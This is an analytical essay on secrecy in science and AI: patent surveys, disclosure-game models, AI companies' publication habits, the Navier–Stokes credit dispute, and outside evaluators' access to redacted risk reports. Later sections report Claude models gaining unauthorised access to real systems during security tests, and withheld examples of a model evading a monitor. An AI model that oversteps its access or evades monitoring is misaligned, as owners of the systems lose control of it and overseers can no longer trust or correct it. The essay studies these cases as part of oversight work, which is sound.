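It is hard to see how patents could discourage many scientists if only 5% check for them. A few aggressive owners, such as DuPont, might account for much of the decline. Some research groups may also have switched to a related method that was free to use, or continued the work inside companies that published less. The study does not cover discoveries that never reached a journal. It shows another weakness of citations as a measure of quality, since an article's citations can fall when its legal status changes, even though its content is the same.

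### How far this evidence applies to AI

Most of these surveys cover university biologists in the United States, and several are about 20 years old. Biologists often need a physical object that takes months to make, such as a cell line or an engineered mouse, and its owner has to spend time and money to supply it. An AI researcher can copy code or a trained model in minutes. Time and expense are therefore weaker excuses for refusing a request in AI, though the size of some datasets and the computing power needed to repeat a large experiment can be just as great an obstacle.

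Patents also matter more to drug companies than to AI companies, for the reasons above, so a survey that finds little harm from patents is not evidence that secrecy does little harm in AI. The surveys by Blumenthal, Campbell, Walsh and Thursby all cover academic researchers, but the leading AI systems come from companies, which can keep work secret as a deliberate policy. For example, Albergotti reports in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* that Anthropic said in 2024 that it held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons.

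The limited evidence on computer scientists is mixed. Thursby and colleagues found them the least likely to reveal results early. But *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, which compared 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences with trainees in computer science and chemical engineering, concluded that withholding was a bigger problem in the life sciences. Among the life science trainees, 23% had been unable to get information or materials behind a published paper, and about half said withholding had slowed their research.

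The two findings are compatible, because researchers in a field can keep results private until publication and then share everything. Fast conferences may also give computer scientists less reason to reveal results early. Preprints have since become routine in AI, so a survey today might find much more early disclosure among academics. Neither study shows how often AI companies choose not to publish finished results.

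### What silence reveals

Outsiders who know that a company has completed a project should take its silence about the project as a very bad sign if disclosure is free and nobody can lie about what they disclose. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed this in 1981.

In their argument, many companies have results whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company wants outsiders to think as highly of its result as possible. If all of them stayed silent, outsiders would assume an average quality of 50, so every company with a result above 50 would gain by disclosing it. The remaining silent companies would have results between 0 and 50, and outsiders would lower their estimate to 25. Every company above 25 would then disclose, and this would continue until only the worst result remained hidden.

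Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this chain stops early if disclosure harms a company, such as by giving useful information to competitors. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 20 points of quality. If companies with results below 40 stay silent, outsiders estimate their quality at 20. A company with a result of exactly 40 ends up with 20 whether it discloses or stays silent, so it has no reason to disclose, but companies with better results still do.

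| Cost of disclosure | Results that stay hidden | Average quality of hidden results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the worst | 0 |
| 10 | Below 20 | 10 |
| 20 | Below 40 | 20 |
| 40 | Below 80 | 40 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 |

When the cost of disclosure is 40, a result of 79 is withheld along with the worst ones, and when the cost is 50 or more, withholding a result is no evidence about its quality.

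Verrecchia assumed that disclosure costs every company the same. With intellectual property, the cost is likely to be highest for the best results, because competitors gain most by copying them. Suppose a third of companies have weak results worth 10, a third have good ones worth 60, and a third have excellent ones worth 100. Disclosure is free for the first two groups but costs the third 95, because rivals would wipe out almost all of its lead. Companies with excellent results stay silent, since disclosing would leave them with only 5. Those with weak results also stay silent, so outsiders value a silent company's results at 55, the average of 10 and 100. Companies with good results disclose, because 60 is better than 55, so the public sees only the good results and neither the weak nor the excellent ones.

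Outsiders also often don't know whether a company has a result to disclose. Suppose again that disclosure is free and qualities are spread evenly, but only half the companies have finished their research. The others have to stay silent, so outsiders can't assume the worst about every silent company. If outsiders expect unfinished research to average 50, the average quality of the silent companies' work settles at about 41. Any company with a finished result below 41 can then stay silent, and outsiders can't tell it apart from those with nothing to report.

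These models assume that companies care what outsiders think and that outsiders reason carefully. Neither is always true, but the models are still a useful guide to how much to infer from a missing paper. If university researchers with no commercial interest publish 90% of their strong results and 40% of their weak ones, the fact that a finished project wasn't published lowers the odds that its result was strong by five-sixths. If a company publishes only 50% of its strong results and 40% of its weak ones, the same fact lowers the odds by only one-sixth.

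A reader can learn more from a narrower omission. A company that describes a new model but leaves out its training method has an obvious commercial reason to do so. If it also leaves out a test score it reported for earlier models, protecting trade secrets is a much less convincing explanation, because a single score would give a competitor little help in copying the model. Disclosing the score would do the company almost no harm unless the score was bad, so this case is close to the one Grossman and Milgrom described.

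## What AI companies publish and what they keep back

A commercial motive for secrecy doesn't show how much AI companies keep secret. Outsiders can count the papers that companies publish, but to learn about what they don't publish, outsiders depend mostly on staff who talk to journalists anonymously and on evaluators who see private material under conditions the companies help set.

### Start-ups without papers

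In July 2026 John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues posted a preprint titled *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. A unicorn is a private company valued at more than $1 billion. In 2015 Ioannidis had publicly questioned the lack of peer-reviewed research behind Theranos, a blood-testing company that later turned out to have committed fraud. 许 (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, an article for *China Science Daily*, that Ioannidis wanted to know whether AI companies followed a similar pattern.

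Researchers searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from all 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if its first or corresponding author worked at the company, which they took as a sign that the company had contributed substantially. This left 2,077 papers, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had no such papers. In 2025, unicorns produced about one in a thousand AI papers.

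The average is 6.6 papers per company, but a few companies dominate the total. The top 5%, or about 16 companies, received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, only eight of about 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the criteria.

The study did not track blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies use to announce new models. It also covered only unicorns, which are private by definition, so it left out large listed companies such as Google and Meta. The figures therefore don't measure how much the whole industry publishes. They also don't measure how much research companies withhold, since a start-up that sells an app built on another company's model may have done no research worth publishing.

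Some AI researchers found the results unsurprising. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas pointed out that AI companies have weaker patent protection than drug companies. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited Google's 2017 transformer paper as the standard cautionary example. Google patented parts of the design, but nobody pays Google to use it.

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, would judge a company's result by whether the company has released enough code, data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for others to verify the result and build on it. He thinks it matters little whether the result appears in a journal or on a blog. By that standard, a blog post with working code can be better evidence than a peer-reviewed paper without it. Emma Pierson of the University of California, Berkeley, worried that research can speed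 up the development of harmful models whether companies publish it or keep it secret.

Ioannidis had earlier studied the papers of highly valued health companies. MedCity News reported that only 34 of 425 papers from companies that were still unicorns were highly cited, as were 47 of 413 from former unicorns. He acknowledged that the scientific literature could lag behind valuations for legitimate reasons. *Voice is the New Blood*, an analysis of health start-ups' websites, cites research that found no effect of publication on a company's valuation. If investors don't reward papers, start-ups with good technology have little more reason to publish than those with bad technology, so a lack of papers is weak evidence that a start-up's technology is bad.

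### Results without methods

Companies also publish reports that leave out details readers would need to check them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's scores on many exams, but not its size, training data, training method or the computing power used. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4. Because it did not say which reason applied to which detail, outsiders cannot tell what it would have released if it had no competitors.

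Peer review does not always force a company to reveal more. In May 2024 *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code for the program, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. One of the referees, Roland Dunbrack, said he had asked for the code and not received it. A reader who relied on the journal's name would have assumed that the referees could run the program. DeepMind released the code for academic use six months after the paper appeared, after researchers protested in an open letter.

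The Chinese company DeepSeek went further by releasing the weights of its R1 model with a preprint in January 2025, then submitting the paper to *Nature*, which published it that September after eight referees reviewed it. In response to their comments, DeepSeek added details about the training data and the model's safety. It also disclosed that training R1 had cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the model it started from. Outsiders had been testing R1 for eight months by the time the paper was published, so the referees contributed more to the description of the method than to the evidence that the model worked.

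Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish an index that scores AI companies on how much they disclose about things such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell to 40 out of 100 in the third edition, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so greater secrecy may not explain the whole fall. The gap between IBM and xAI is more informative, because both were scored on the same questions in the same year. It suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do, though IBM may have less to lose by revealing how it trains its models.

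### Google DeepMind's publication rules

The most detailed account of a large company's rules appeared in the *Financial Times* in April 2025. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former scientists told the newspaper that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish by adding stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. They said the company wanted to protect its lead.

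The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Staff said the company was reluctant to release results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than rivals' models, and one said it had stopped a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. Google DeepMind said it was committed to advancing AI research and was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish.

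The company's reply confirms that it was changing its policies. The claims about the length of the embargo, the vetting and the blocked papers come only from people the newspaper did not name. Seven sources are better than one, but scientists who have just had a paper refused may be especially willing to talk, and they may not know whether managers refused it because of its quality or to protect Gemini.

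A six-month embargo would delay a preprint by six months, but it could delay a conference paper longer. A paper ready in early May would miss that year's NeurIPS deadline, and its next major conference after the embargo would probably be ICML the following July, seven months after NeurIPS. Meanwhile, another group might publish the same idea and get the credit.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the restrictions marked "the end of an era of openness". She doubted that DeepMind would now release a project as important as AlphaFold so readily. Her company builds an AI tool for searching and analysing research, so it has a direct interest in other people's papers.

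Other companies tightened their publication rules before DeepMind did. For years, technology companies had recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. In early 2024, Semafor reported that leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

Later accounts of other companies resemble the one about DeepMind. *The Information* reported in October 2025 that Meta had added another internal review before its research laboratory, FAIR, could publish, which upset some staff. In December 2025 *Wired* cited four unnamed people who said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI, had written to colleagues about a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research.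 Cunningham's message is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts because its author is named, but it describes one team.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Academics also have reasons to keep unfinished work from AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The solution led to a dispute over where the method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic but had not published the work. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about it.

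OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but OpenAI says its model could not have learned from those prompts.

These are two separate routes by which an idea might have reached the company. A person can pass on the main idea of an approach without showing anyone a manuscript, so OpenAI's denial that it saw the work does not fully answer the first claim. Records of what data the company used to train the model, and when, would help to settle the second, but only OpenAI can inspect them. Neither side is neutral, since OpenAI is defending its own conduct and Buckmaster's co-author works for its main competitor.

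Even a rumour about which approach works could be valuable. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours. Suppose ten approaches had looked equally promising, only one worked, and testing each took a run of that size. A team trying them in random order would need 5.5 runs on average, so knowing the right one in advance would save 4.5 runs, or about four million agent-hours.

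On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force, which is a stronger result. Terence Tao discussed it on his blog that month. The release makes it more plausible that the two had been close to a solution in September, although by November they had also had ten weeks to study OpenAI's proof. It does not show what OpenAI had heard.

The dispute is about originality and credit, not whether OpenAI's theorem is true, which a proof checker verified. A referee would also have struggled to judge originality and credit, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had published nothing to compare the theorem with. An early preprint would have publicly dated their work, but it would also have revealed the method to a company that could put thousands of agents to work on it the same day. Mathematicians who see that risk may share less with colleagues and choose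 their AI tools more carefully.

### What is missing and what is selected

Secrecy makes peer review less informative even for papers that companies had no part in. A referee can compare a submission only with public work. If a company solved the same problem a year earlier but didn't publish the solution, the referee will reasonably mark the paper as original. Similarly, a conference may accept a university group's paper because it shows that a new method trains models 5% more efficiently than the best published one. But if the leading companies already use a secret method that is 10% better than the published one, the new method may add nothing to it.

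A missing publication record is also a poor guide to a person's ability. An engineer who has spent three years improving a company's training runs may have no recent papers, and hiring committees that count papers will undervalue that engineer compared with someone who stayed at a university.

Companies publish only some of their research, and a favourable result is weaker evidence if they are more likely to publish favourable results. Suppose an internal study has a 70% chance of a reassuring result if a model is safe, and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the company publishes every study, a reassuring paper multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 70/30, or 2.3. Now suppose it publishes all the reassuring studies but only a fifth of the others. Then 92% of the published studies are reassuring if the model is safe and 68% if it isn't, so a reassuring paper multiplies the odds by only 1.35.

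An unfavourable paper becomes stronger evidence under the same rule. It cuts the odds that the model is safe to a quarter, compared with a little under half if the company published everything. Peer review can't correct for this because referees never see the studies the company keeps back, so the published papers can mislead as a group even if each one is accurate.

This matters most if staff are right that companies withhold comparisons in which their own models do worse, because outsiders can't tell that anything is missing.

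Companies do publish some findings that count against them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had reported three of the cases in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August only because it was preparing them to share with an outside evaluator, METR. It found the fourth case during this work, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

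### Evaluators in place of referees

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about their risks. For safety claims, evaluators like METR now do some of the work that journal referees do for papers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. Readers could therefore judge the reviewers more easily than they could for a conference paper, where reviews are normally anonymous if they are published at all.

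METR sometimes reviews a report more than once, as a journal's referees do. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its users' work, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A journal could have refused to publish the report until Anthropic fixed the argument, but the report was already public, so METR (2026) could only publish its criticism and say that it expected the company to revise the text.

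Money and access also make evaluators less independent than referees. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the group accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. METR also lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models that it did without the companies' involvement, which anyone can do when a model's weights are downloadable. An evaluator needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model, and may want that permission again next year. Other evaluators do take money. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the company, was Faculty, an AI firm owned by Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty, and acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that evaluation should not work this way.

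A technical arrangement can protect the secrets of both an AI company and its evaluator during a test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which an evaluator called AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google never saw. AVERI encrypted its questions and sent them to a protected part of Google's computers, which ran only code that both sides had approved. Google kept its model weights hidden, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This avoids much of Arrow's disclosure paradox, because an evaluator can judge the model without learning how it works. But AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score, so the public did not learn how Gemini performed.

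### The fight over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters then reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people who knew about the negotiations, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

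According to these sources, the companies feared that people working inside one laboratory would take its secrets to another. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that judging a model's risk may require information a company regards as crucial intellectual property. For instance, a description of how a company trained a model could help a competitor copy the model, but it could also help an evaluator see whether the training rewarded deception.

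Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to the two sources, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all its work. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

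A week later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in a METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after the company's comments. But Anthropic's formal rights over the review by METR, which had worked with the company for years, were stronger than its reply to Reuters suggested. METR had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced new ones.

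Anthropic published the new terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to examiners stationed inside a bank. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

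These announcements are better evidence of the current rules than Reuters' anonymous sources, who were describing an unfinished negotiation. But they don't show how the companies will use their rights. A "narrow" redaction could remove a trade secret unrelated to safety, or it could remove the one example that persuaded the evaluator.

The table shows how METR's terms varied over 2026.

| METR's report | What METR could use | What companies could do | What readers learn about cuts |
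|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Private information from several companies | Redact or anonymise private information, or withdraw | Only cuts that METR judged highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact anything or veto publication | Anthropic made none |
| Review of Anthropic's research automation section, November | The internal report and extensive private data | Redact private information | Every cut important to the conclusions |

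The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR acknowledges that it left out several interesting details supporting its main claims and did not mark each omission. It describes deciding which omissions were relevant enough to mention as "a subjective judgment call". Readers therefore knew that METR had stronger evidence than it published, but not which parts of the report were missing details.

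### What the redacted risk report left out

Anthropic published its second Risk Report of the year on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The public version (*Risk Report*, 2026) is redacted. It has a long section on the chance that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe, in which Claude itself reviews the argument. Claude belongs to the same family as the models being assessed, so its review is hardly an independent check.

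The company disclosed a good deal that was unflattering. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and revealed an internal model that it did not plan to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to another admission, that for about eleven months conversations with contractors had run without the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the document, also discusses a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Under the disclosure models, readers can safely infer from such candour that the company left out nothing worse only if it had little to lose by revealing the rest.

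METR could test the inference because Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and its training of the models' behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

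The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true.

A company may have good reasons to withhold such examples, since an account of how a model evaded a monitor could help someone else do the same. But an omission can mislead readers whatever the motive. METR reduced this risk by describing in general terms how the withheld examples changed its view, though readers still could not check whether the examples justified the change.

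The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report, much as a referee relies on a manuscript, and did not have the wider access that Anthropic announced that month. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic also supplied extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders cannot repeat that analysis because most of the data remain private.
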